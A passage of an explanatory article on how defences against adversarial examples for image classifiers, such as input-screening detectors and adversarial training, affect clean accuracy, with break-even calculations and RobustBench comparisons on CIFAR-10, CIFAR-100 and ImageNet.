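# Clean accuracy under input screening, adversarial training and other defences

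## What counts as clean accuracy when a defence can refuse an input?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Today's classifiers learn from labelled examples and do well on ordinary pictures, but someone who wants a wrong answer can often get one by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Malware detectors, spam filters and language models have similar weaknesses, and researchers have worked actively on defences against manipulated inputs for more than a decade.

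A model-modifying defence retrains, edits or replaces the model so that manipulation has less effect on it. A screening defence leaves the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged and acts on the inputs, either before they reach the model or alongside it. Whether screening hurts performance on ordinary inputs depends on how one measures performance, and especially on how one counts harmless inputs that the screen rejects. A common argument for screening is that it can't hurt this performance because the model is unchanged, whereas retraining for robustness makes a model somewhat worse at its normal job.

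### Accuracy with and without an attacker

Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, write a classifier as a function from ℝⁿ to {1, …, k}. It takes *n* numbers (for a picture, its pixel values) and returns the number of a class. The classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unmanipulated inputs that it labels correctly. Much of the evidence on defences comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes.

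Accuracy under attack is harder to define because it depends on what the attacker may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, say that every defence should state a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Most work on images limits the attacker's capabilities with a perturbation budget, ε. An altered input *x′* is a legitimate attack on *x* only if the distance between them is at most ε.

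The three common distances are the number of pixels changed (ℓ₀), the Euclidean distance (ℓ₂), and the largest change to any single value (ℓ∞). The most common setting on CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets the attacker change every colour value in the picture by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Robust accuracy is then the share of inputs for which the classifier gives the correct label at every point within the manipulation budget, a distance ε from the input. The unaltered input is one of those points, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Researchers cannot check every point in practice, so they run strong attacks and count the inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. The measured figure is therefore an upper estimate, which a better attack may lower.

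Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats poorly, since a real attacker needn't keep the change small. They defend the practice by arguing that a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too.

Four families of defence matter for the comparison. Adversarial training changes the model by adding adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. Certified defences come with a proof that no change within the budget can alter the model's label for a given input. Such proofs usually need a network designed for the purpose, and Carlini and colleagues point out that they cover only the particular inputs checked. A detector screens inputs by computing a suspicion score for each one and rejecting those that score above a threshold. A filter also screens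 inputs, but it alters every input instead of rejecting any, for instance by blurring it or coarsening its colours, to remove any manipulation before the model receives it.

Leaving the model unchanged guarantees only that the same input will get the same label as before. But users deal with the whole system. A filter changes the input before the model receives it, and a detector can keep the model's answer from reaching the user. If a detector rejects an ordinary photograph of a cat that the old system labelled "cat", it would be odd to say that accuracy on ordinary inputs hasn't changed.

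### Where the false alarms fall

There are two ways to report the accuracy of a system that can refuse an input. Accepted accuracy is the share the model gets right among the ordinary inputs that the detector lets through. End-to-end clean accuracy is the share it gets right among all ordinary inputs, with each rejected input counted as an error.

Accepted accuracy is an established measure in the study of classifiers that may abstain to avoid mistakes. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) list it as "prediction quality" in their survey of that field, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. They explain that a system can raise its accepted accuracy by answering only the easiest cases, so one also has to know its coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer.

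*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) uses the stricter count, in which rejecting an unperturbed input is an error. Otherwise, a program that rejected everything would score as perfectly robust.

The relation between the two measures takes a little arithmetic. Write *a* for the model's clean accuracy and *f* for the detector's false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly flags. Suppose first that alarms are independent of errors, meaning that the detector is no more likely to flag an input the model would get wrong than one it would get right. Then

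end-to-end clean accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*)

while accepted accuracy is just *a*. Under independence, then, accepted accuracy shows no cost whatever the false-alarm rate. A detector that rejected half of all ordinary inputs would leave it exactly where it was and would cut end-to-end accuracy in half.

Alarms need not be independent of errors, and the extremes are easy to work out. In the worst case every alarm lands on an input that the model would have labelled correctly, and end-to-end accuracy falls to *a* − *f*. In the best case the alarms land on the model's own mistakes first. Those inputs were errors anyway, so rejecting them costs nothing, and end-to-end accuracy stays at *a* until the detector runs out of mistakes to flag. That happens when *f* exceeds 1 − *a*, and from there on the ceiling is 1 − *f*. Put together:

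*a* − *f* ≤ end-to-end clean accuracy ≤ the smaller of *a* and 1 − *f*

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) attached a detector with a 4.93% false-alarm rate to a CIFAR-10 model with 94.84% clean accuracy. If false alarms are independent of the model's mistakes, the whole system gets 0.9484 × 0.9507, or about 90.2%, of ordinary inputs right. That figure falls to 89.9% if every alarm lands on an input the model would have classified correctly. It stays at 94.8% if every alarm lands on a mistake, which is possible because mistakes make up 5.16% of inputs. Accepted accuracy for the same system lies between 94.6% and 99.8%. Depending on the measure and on where the alarms fall, one could truthfully say that this detector lowers accuracy by almost five points, leaves it unchanged, or raises it by almost five points.

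Whether refusals fall mainly on inputs the model would misclassify depends partly on the type of rejector. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish separated rejectors, which examine only the input and share no information with the model, from dependent rejectors, which use the model's output, typically its confidence. A separated rejector cannot directly target the model's mistakes, so it is reasonable to assume at first that its refusals are independent of them, although unusual images may well be both suspicious and hard to classify. A dependent rejector tends to flag inputs on which the model has low confidence, and the model is wrong more often on those inputs.

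Xu and colleagues' detector is of the dependent kind. It runs the model on the original image and on simplified copies, and raises an alarm if the predictions differ too much. Its end-to-end accuracy is therefore probably somewhat above 90.2%. How far above depends on how often the alarms coincide with the model's mistakes, which can't be worked out from the false-alarm rate alone.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

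RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, lists an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from 2018 with 87.14% clean accuracy and one from 2024 with 93.68%. Neither model ever refuses an input, so their clean accuracy is the same as their end-to-end clean accuracy. Under the independence assumption, the screened system's 90.2% is about 3 points above the 2018 model and about 3.5 points below the 2024 model.

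The same comparison gives a more portable number. Let *m* be the clean accuracy of the modified model. The two systems tie when *a*(1 − *f*) = *m*, which gives a break-even false-alarm rate of

*f*\* = 1 − *m*/*a*

A detector that raises fewer false alarms than this costs less clean accuracy than the modified model does, and a detector that raises more costs more. With *a* at 94.84%, the break-even rate is about 8.1% against the 2018 model and about 1.2% against the 2024 one. Six years of progress in adversarial training cut the allowance for false alarms from roughly one ordinary input in twelve to roughly one in eighty. The allowance also depends on where the alarms fall:

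| Where the false alarms fall | End-to-end accuracy at *f* = 4.93% | Break-even rate against 87.14% (2018) | Break-even rate against 93.68% (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on inputs the model would get right | 89.9% | 7.7% | 1.2% |
| Independently of the model's errors | 90.2% | 8.1% | 1.2% |
| On the model's errors first | 94.8% | 12.9% | 6.3% |

The detector beats the 2018 model in every row, but it loses to the 2024 model unless it rejects very few correctly labelled inputs. To tie, it could reject correctly labelled inputs amounting to only 1.16% of the total, so about three quarters of its alarms would have to be for mistakes by the model it protects. It would have to catch nearly three quarters of those mistakes while flagging fewer than one clean image in twenty. That isn't impossible, but it would require the detector to be excellent at finding the model's errors, which its designers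 did not build it to do.

Sampling error makes little difference to this comparison. Xu and colleagues measured the false-alarm rate on only about 550 ordinary images, so 4.93% is about 27 alarms, and the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 7%. Both break-even rates in the independent case lie outside that range.

A bigger worry is that the compared models differ in more than their defences. The screened model is a DenseNet, a design from 2016–17, and the 2018 model is a WideResNet-34-10. The 2024 model is a much larger WideResNet-94-16 trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. Its size and extra data surely account for some of its 93.68% accuracy, and an undefended network with the same advantages might do better than 94.84%.

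A defence's measured loss of clean accuracy depends on the reference model, the undefended model it is compared with. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) criticises papers on robust models for almost never stating one, and proposes several: an undefended model of the same architecture, the best undefended model of the same year, or a summary of the whole field of undefended models. Even for the same architecture, RobustBench gives its undefended WideResNet-28-10 a clean accuracy of 94.78%, while Bunzel gives 96.0%. That difference of 1.2 points is as large as the 2024 model's entire apparent loss.

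Screening also has an advantage here, because a detector leaves the model unchanged and an operator can in principle attach it to the most accurate model available. Bunzel puts the accuracy of the best undefended CIFAR-10 model at 99.5%. Replacing the DenseNet with that model raises the break-even rate against the 2024 model from 1.2% to about 5.9%, so a detector with a false-alarm rate of 4.93% would come out ahead. This assumes that the detector would raise no more alarms on the new model than on the old one, which someone would have to measure.

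A detector's false-alarm rate depends on the threshold its designers choose. Xu and colleagues set theirs so that no more than 5% of the ordinary images used for tuning would exceed it, but they could have chosen a limit of 1% or 10%. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise anyone proposing a defence that abstains to report how its refusals affect clean accuracy and to draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Such a curve usually plots the share of attacks caught against the share of ordinary inputs flagged, with one point for each threshold. Here it shows how clean accuracy falls as the rejection threshold changes.

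Two points on the curve for the CIFAR-10 detector show why this is good advice. At a false-alarm rate of 4.93%, the detector caught 84.53% of successful attacks. When Xu and colleagues lowered the rate to 1.28%, close to the break-even rate against the 2024 model, it caught 61.88%. If a paper reports a single clean accuracy without the curve, readers may see the loss of clean accuracy at one setting and the protection at another.

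### How common attacks are

So far the comparison has covered only how much clean accuracy a defence loses. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the defence protects against and how often that happens. Carlini and colleagues argue that if attacks are very unlikely and an error under attack does no great harm, *any* loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

Let π be the attack share, the proportion of incoming inputs that an attacker has manipulated. If every attacker finds the worst manipulation within the budget, and attackers start from the same sort of inputs that everyone else sends, then

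average accuracy = (1 − π) × clean accuracy + π × robust accuracy

RobustBench's undefended model has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so it misclassifies every input that a competent attacker perturbs within the budget. The 2024 model has 93.68% and 73.71%. Adversarial training therefore lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by 1.10 points and raises it on attacked inputs by 73.71 points. If a fraction π of inputs are attacks, the two models have equal average accuracy when (1 − π) × 1.10 = π × 73.71, which gives π ≈ 1.5%. The undefended model has the higher average accuracy when fewer than about one input in 68 is an attack.

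For the 2018 model, with 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 14.8%, so that model would be worth using only if roughly one input in seven were hostile. The threshold also depends on the undefended model used for comparison. If that model has Bunzel's 96.0% clean accuracy, and still no robustness, the threshold for the 2024 model doubles to about 3%.

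The calculation's biggest flaw is that average accuracy treats all errors alike. An ordinary error is usually an accident with no particular victim, while an attacker causes an error deliberately. If an attacker's success does ten times the harm of an ordinary mistake, the threshold for the 2024 model drops from 1.5% to about 0.15%, and if it does a hundred times the harm, the threshold drops to 0.015%. A low attack share is therefore an argument against defending only when the stakes are also low.

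Realistic values of π vary by setting, and hard numbers are scarce. In network intrusion detection, where a model looks for hostile traffic, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that any real attacker had evaded a detector by using a model's gradients, which show which small changes to an input would mislead the model most. The paper argues that simple, blind changes to the traffic are the more practical threat. If that is right, π for the attacks that most defences train against may be close to zero in that field. The lack of evidence is weaker support for this than it sounds, though, because a successful intrusion might leave no trace of how it was done.

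Research evaluations, by contrast, often assume that attacks are common. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), which tests defences that keep track of past queries and learn to respond to them, sets the probability that a query is hostile at one half. When the trained defences were rerun with no attacks, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by between 0.4 and 1.1 points, for instance from 91.55% to 90.91%. The drop is small, but it shows that the clean accuracy of a defence tuned to expect attacks depends on π, whereas the formula above treats it as a constant. According to the paper, the attack share depends on the environment, and an operator can retrain the defence to suit it.

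The share of inputs that are attacks also determines what fraction of alarms are correct. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are attacks, a detector with the error rates that Xu and colleagues measured will flag about 85 of the 100 attacks and about 488 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs, so roughly 85% of its alarms will be false. Because real inputs are mostly harmless, Xu and colleagues set their threshold by the false-alarm rate rather than by overall accuracy on an equal mix of attacks and ordinary inputs.

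Including a detector in the formula for average accuracy requires a version of robust accuracy that allows for rejection. The standard one is Tramèr's definition of robust accuracy with detection. An input counts as a success if the system labels it correctly when clean and, under every allowed manipulation, either rejects it or labels it correctly. The system may therefore reject manipulated versions of an input, but it fails if it rejects the clean original.

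The 84.53% detection rate is unsuitable for this purpose because it comes from attacks whose designers did not know the detector was there. Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence, following the old security principle that a system shouldn't depend on its design staying secret. They consider success against non-adaptive attacks necessary but "of very limited utility" as evidence, because most published defences that looked strong on such tests failed soon afterwards. Xu and colleagues did try an adaptive attack, but only on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One can therefore calculate how much clean accuracy their CIFAR-10 detector loses, but not how much protection it provides, and comparing its 84.53% with the 2024 model's 73.71% would be unfair to the 2024 model.

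### What a refusal costs

End-to-end clean accuracy counts a refused input as a wrong answer, which is often too heavy a penalty. The theory of how to set the penalty goes back to early work by C. K. Chow, which researchers still use as the benchmark.

Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a refusal cost *c*. Chow's rule, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states for any number of classes, is to refuse whenever the probability of the most likely class is at most 1 − *c*. Answering with that class costs, on average, the probability that it is wrong, so refusing is better when that probability exceeds *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two classes and a refusal cost of 0.2, where the system should answer only if it is more than 80% sure. As *c* rises, refusing makes sense in fewer cases. With two classes, it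 no longer helps once *c* reaches 0.5, as *ATRO* (2020) notes, because the more likely class is wrong at most half the time. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, the corresponding limit is 0.9.

End-to-end clean accuracy corresponds to *c* = 1. At that price an ideal classifier would never refuse an ordinary input, so the measure is bound to look harsh on any system that does. One can redo the break-even sum with a general *c*. Under independence, the screened system's average cost on ordinary inputs is (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*) + *cf*, the modified model's is 1 − *m*, and the two are equal when

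*f*\* = (*a* − *m*) / (*c* − (1 − *a*))

which applies so long as a refusal costs more than the model's ordinary error rate. At *c* = 1 this reduces to the earlier formula. At *c* = 0.5 the break-even rate against the 2024 model rises from 1.2% to 2.6%, and at *c* = 0.2 it reaches 7.8%. Turned round, the detector with a 4.93% false-alarm rate has the lower cost on ordinary inputs as long as a refusal costs less than about 0.29 of an error. The question of whether that detector is "cheaper" than adversarial training comes down, in this example, to whether a refusal is more or less than about 29% as bad as a mistake.

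A refusal is sometimes plainly less harmful than an error. Hendrickx and colleagues describe systems for medical diagnosis and engineering that pass uncertain cases to a human expert. If an expert is available and the queue is short, a refusal takes a few minutes of that person's time, whereas a wrong diagnosis may do much more harm. The benefit depends on the expert having time for the false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 4.93%, a system that handles a million ordinary inputs a day sends 49,300 of them for review.

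A refusal is less safe when no one is ready to take over. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) note that abstaining is often much safer for a self-driving car than acting on a wrong prediction. But they also describe a car that rejects a speed-limit sign. The car may not know how to react, so a person has to step in and adjust the speed. That person may not be paying attention and may act too late. The refusal can then do nearly as much harm as an error, or more if the error would have been a slightly wrong speed.

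Chen and colleagues also found that the usual measures, such as robust accuracy with detection, penalise refusing an exactly clean input but not refusing one that has been changed very slightly. They therefore propose a rejection loss that is highest for a clean input and does not rise as the manipulation grows. In one version, the loss falls linearly from 1 at no change to 0 at the full budget ε.

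Their example of what goes wrong without such a penalty is CCAT, a detector-like defence tested on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. It did well by the standard measures, refusing 1.82% of clean inputs and reaching 75.50% robust accuracy with detection. Yet for 99.30% of the test images, some change no larger than 0.02, a twentieth of the budget, made it refuse. These changes were chosen to provoke a refusal, so random camera noise would not necessarily do the same. But an attacker who only wants to deny service could do so on almost any image with a change this small, and each of those refusals would count as a success under the standard score.

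## How much clean accuracy does adversarial training cost?

An adversarially trained model never refuses an input, so the drop in clean accuracy measures its full loss of performance on ordinary inputs. It is hard to choose which undefended model to compare it with. On CIFAR-10 alone, the drop ranges from about 1 percentage point (the best robust model compared with a modest undefended one) to about 12 (the average robust model compared with the best undefended one).

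### How the training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to reduce a loss *L*, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training does the same, but on the worst version of each image that the attacker's budget allows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, whose model holds the CIFAR-10 record, write the objective as a minimum over a maximum:

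min over θ of 𝔼 [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

Here *f* is the network with weights θ, *x* is an image, *y* is its label, δ is the attacker's change to the image, and 𝔼 is the average over the training data. The trainer picks θ to minimise the average loss when the attacker uses the δ that maximises the loss on each image.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers use an approximate search, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random change within the budget. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, and then moves every value a small fixed amount in the direction that increases it. If a value is now more than ε from the original, PGD moves it back to the limit. Bartoldson and colleagues use a budget of 8/255 and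 take ten steps of 2/255 per image, which is enough to move a value from one end of its allowed range to the other.

To update the weights, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the paper behind the 2018 model on RobustBench, simply replaces each image with its attacked version and trains as usual. Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. But according to Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, if the loss is smooth, the gradient at the worst perturbation still gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Real training finds only an approximately worst perturbation, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily in the paper's experiments.

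In Bartoldson and colleagues' method, each adversarial training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, mostly because of the search for attacks. They measure computation in forward passes, meaning single runs of the network on an image. An ordinary step takes about three: one for the prediction and the equivalent of two for working out how to change the weights. Their adversarial step takes about 27. The ten-step search takes 20 of those, the clean image's prediction takes one, and the final update, which uses both the clean and the attacked image, takes six.

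### Trading clean accuracy for a wider margin

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, where its label changes, so an attacker can push them across. One can calculate both from a leaderboard, since boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. On RobustBench, the undefended CIFAR-10 model has a natural error of 5.2% and a boundary error of 94.8%, while the 2018 adversarially trained model has 12.9% and 43.1%. Adversarial training more than halved the boundary error but raised natural error by almost 8 points.

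Zhang and colleagues built a training method, TRADES, on this split. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) has the version for many classes. Leaving out that paper's additions, the loss on one image is

*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( *p*(*x* + δ) ‖ *p*(*x*) )

where *p* is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises the network if an allowed change to the image can shift its answer, whatever that answer is.

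The second term doesn't include the correct label *y*. A network that gave the same probabilities for every image would reduce this term to zero, its minimum, but would be useless as a classifier. So as β grows, training gives more weight to stable predictions relative to correct ones. At β = 0, the loss is the ordinary classification loss.

Zhang and colleagues show the two extremes with a toy example in which the numbers from 0 to 1 are divided into strips of width ε and the correct label alternates from strip to strip. A classifier that follows the strips has 100% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, because a perturbation of up to ε can move any input into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always gives the same label gets 50% on both. TRADES approaches the strip-following classifier when β is near zero and the constant one when β is very large. The trade-off is much milder on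 real images, and useful values of β lie in between (Bartoldson and colleagues use β = 5).

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared plain adversarial training with TRADES on CIFAR-10, retraining models with both methods in the same code. With ResNet-18, a small network, plain adversarial training reached 82.92% clean and 46.74% robust accuracy, and TRADES reached 79.67% and 47.62%. Clean accuracy was therefore 3.3 points lower with TRADES, and robust accuracy was 0.9 points higher. By the formula in the previous section, TRADES has the higher average accuracy only if more than about 79% of inputs are attacks. With a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, TRADES lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.9.

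The original models make TRADES look much better. On RobustBench, the TRADES model from 2019 has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy, against 87.14% and 44.04% for the plain model from 2018 with the same architecture. That is 2.2 points for 9. Most of the difference between the two comparisons probably comes from training details, such as when to stop, that researchers have since improved for both methods. (The TRADES entry also uses a very slightly smaller budget.)

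Clean accuracy depends on the size of the budget at least as much as on the form of the loss, so a reported drop in accuracy applies only to the budget used in training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tests fast adversarial training, which replaces the ten-step search with a single step. With the paper's own method, a WideResNet-28-10 has 89.0% clean accuracy when trained against a budget of 2/255, 85.7% at 4/255, 79.8% at 8/255 and 71.1% at 12/255.

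A small loss of clean accuracy can mean that adversarial training worked well or that it failed. In the same experiments, the simplest fast method kept 80.2% clean accuracy at 12/255, 9 points more than the paper's method, but its robust accuracy was zero. The network had learned to resist only the single-step attack used in training.

### The gap across 186 models

Bunzel's July 2026 benchmark, which the previous section used for its reference models, is the widest measurement of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. It covers all 186 robust models on RobustBench, in four tracks. Two tracks use CIFAR-10, with 98 models for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 20 for an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5. The third has 38 models for CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small pictures in 100 classes, again with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The fourth has 30 models for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000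 classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

Bunzel subtracts the clean accuracy of an undefended reference model from that of each robust model. The references include the same-architecture and same-year models, as well as the best and the median undefended model on a public leaderboard. Only 90 of the 186 robust models have a published accuracy for an undefended model with exactly the same architecture. Bunzel calls these direct matches and uses a related network as a proxy for nearly all the others.

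| Track | Mean gap, same architecture (direct matches) | Mean gap, best undefended model | Break-even false-alarm rate, same architecture | Break-even false-alarm rate, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −7.9 points (41 models) | −12.0 points | 8% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 0.5 | −4.0 points (9 models) | −7.7 points | 4% | 8% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −14.0 points (10 models) | −29.5 points | 18% | 31% |
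| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | −8.5 points (30 models) | −17.9 points | 10% | 20% |

Most of the difference in clean accuracy between a robust network and an undefended one of the same design comes from how the two were trained. That makes it the right comparison for measuring what adversarial training does to a network. Comparing a robust model with the best undefended model shows how much accuracy an operator gives up by choosing the robust one. The reasons for that gap may have nothing to do with robustness, since the undefended model may simply be larger or have a newer design.

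The choice of undefended baseline matters a lot on ImageNet, where the leaderboard's undefended models range from 38.1% to 91.0% accuracy. The average robust model is 17.9 points behind the best of them but only 9.5 points behind the median, which is close to the 8.5-point gap for matched architectures. About half of the 17.9-point gap is therefore the difference between the median undefended model and the best one. Matching by year changes almost nothing on CIFAR-10, because the best undefended model had already reached 99.37% in 2019 and nearly every robust model is therefore compared with about the same baseline.

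Even comparing models with the same architecture doesn't fully isolate the effect of adversarial training. About a quarter of the robust models for CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞) and CIFAR-100 used extra training data, which probably makes their accuracy gaps smaller than adversarial training alone would produce. On ImageNet, Bunzel takes the undefended accuracies from an original training recipe rather than a later, improved one, which also makes the gaps look smaller.

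The benchmark's CIFAR-100 average that includes proxies, −17.5 points, is probably wrong. Bunzel puts a CIFAR-100 model with 75.13% clean accuracy 20.21 points below its proxy, which would make the proxy 95.34% accurate. That is the proxy's accuracy on *CIFAR-10*. An undefended WideResNet-28-10 gets only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The ten direct matches don't seem to have this problem, so −14.0 is the safer figure, although ten models is not many. The tables are also more reliable than the figure captions. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.5%.

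The extremes on CIFAR-10 are misleading too. The worst gap in the ℓ∞ track, −54.8 points against the best undefended model, belongs to a certified network (the subject of the next section) with 44.73% clean accuracy. It has only five layers and is much smaller than its competitors. Leaving it out would move the track's average gap only from −12.0 to −11.6 points. The smallest gap among the direct matches, −2.18 points, is between an undefended ResNet-18 with 93.02% clean accuracy and a defended one that RobustBench lists with 90.84% clean and 1.35% robust accuracy, which is almost no protection. A few such failed defences at the bottom of the leaderboard make the average loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness look slightly smaller than it is.

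### What the gaps allow a detector

The values in the last two columns of the table were calculated from these averages with the break-even formula from the previous section, *f*\* = 1 − *m*/*a*. On CIFAR-10, the median undefended accuracy among direct matches is 96.00% and the mean gap is 7.92 points, so *f*\* is 7.92/96.00, or about 8%. The rates are approximate because they combine a mean gap with a median accuracy, and they assume that false alarms are independent of the model's errors.

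A detector with the 4.93% false-alarm rate that Xu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 would have higher clean accuracy than the average robust model of the same architecture in three of the four tracks. It would do slightly worse on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ₂ budget, which is the weakest attack of the four and the one where adversarial training lowers clean accuracy least. On CIFAR-100, a detector could reject one in six ordinary inputs and still do slightly better than the average robust model. These figures don't show whether detectors would keep the same false-alarm rates on harder datasets.

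The averages also favour the detector, because they include old models that nobody would choose today. Bunzel reports the ten most robust models in each track separately. Their clean accuracy trails the best undefended model's by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 5.7 with the ℓ₂ budget, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. The break-even rates fall from 12%, 8%, 31% and 20% to about 6%, 6%, 22% and 14%, respectively. So the choice of robust model matters a good deal on CIFAR-10, where the leading models are well ahead of the average, and somewhat less on the harder datasets.

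CIFAR-100 is the hardest dataset on every measure. The best single adversarially trained model on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, compared with 93.68% and 73.71% for its CIFAR-10 counterpart. A likely reason is that CIFAR-100 divides the same number of training images among ten times as many classes, so the network has fewer examples of each class and must separate more classes by the same margin.

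### Six years of progress on CIFAR-10

Between 2018 and 2024, the clean accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench rose from 87.14% to 93.68%, and its robust accuracy rose from 44.04% to 73.71%. Both rose, so the gains can't have come from trading one for the other. Under Zhang and colleagues' split of robust error, natural error fell from 12.9% to 6.3% and boundary error from 43.1% to 20.0%.

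From 2018 to 2022, researchers improved robustness while clean accuracy stayed roughly the same. Bunzel's yearly averages for robust CIFAR-10 models show clean accuracy of 87.1% in 2018, 84.6% in 2020 and 87.5% in 2022. The average then jumped to 93.2% in 2023.

A large part of the later jump came from training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and researchers began to add synthetic ones from image generators. RobustBench has several entries for the same large network, WideResNet-70-16, with different amounts of synthetic data:

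| Synthetic training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million, from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first million images added 3 points of clean accuracy and 7 of robust accuracy. Increasing the number to 100 million added very little clean accuracy. The 2023 model used 50 million images and gained 4.5 points of clean accuracy, which suggests that the quality of the images mattered more than the number. The table can't prove this, because its entries come from different papers with different training recipes. But Bartoldson and colleagues varied image quality while keeping the recipe fixed, and also found that better images gave better results.

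Larger networks seem to improve mostly robust accuracy, whereas good synthetic data improves clean accuracy too. One of the 2021 papers reports results for three sizes of network trained with the same 100 million synthetic images. The smallest, a PreActResNet-18, reached 87.35% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy. A WideResNet-28-10 reached 87.50% and 63.38%, and the largest, a WideResNet-70-16, reached 88.74% and 66.10%. From the smallest to the largest, robust accuracy rose by 7.6 points and clean accuracy by 1.4.

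In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas for how a robust model's loss depends on the network's size and on the amount and quality of its data, then used them to choose the best size for a given amount of computing. They found that the 2023 record-holder was too large for the amount of computing it used. With the same amount, a network less than a third of its size was about a percentage point more accurate under attack, at 71.59%, and nearly as accurate on clean images, at 93.11%.

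Their record model, a WideResNet-94-16, was trained on 500 million synthetic images, 300 million of them distinct, with one real image for every seven synthetic ones. Training took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, a very large number for a dataset of thumbnail-sized images. The model's robust accuracy was 3.0 points higher than the 2023 model's, but its clean accuracy was only 0.4 points higher.

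Bartoldson and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating their formulas, that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times what they used, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

They also found a reason for the ceiling. They showed people the 2,629 attacked test images that their model got wrong. Assuming people would have labelled all the others correctly, average human accuracy is also about 90%. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had changed them so much that their original labels no longer fitted. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.5% instead of 73.7%. The study was small (three people, all from the research team, plus the language model GPT-4), but it suggests that a budget of 8/255 is large enough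 to change what some of these tiny pictures show. It isn't clear that a model should keep the original label for such a picture, and training it to do so may cause part of the loss in clean accuracy.

Nobody seems to have beaten the record since. As of April 2026, RobustBench had no CIFAR-10 entry from after 2024. MeanSparse, a variant of the record model, appears to do better, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks that the leaderboard runs on every model. Bunzel names it as the most robust. But RobustBench also lists a stronger attack result that lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, below the original model's. Two other entries from 2024 have higher clean accuracy, at about 95%, because they mix a robust network with an ordinary one. The lack of newer entries may reflect how often people submit models more than the state of research, since work on the training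 method has continued.

### Training methods that aim to shrink the gap

Not everyone can generate hundreds of millions of images, and many researchers regard extra data as an unfair advantage when comparing training methods. They instead try to change what the network has to learn. Two recent papers with Yanyun Wang as first author start from the idea that ordinary adversarial training requires the network to learn too much.

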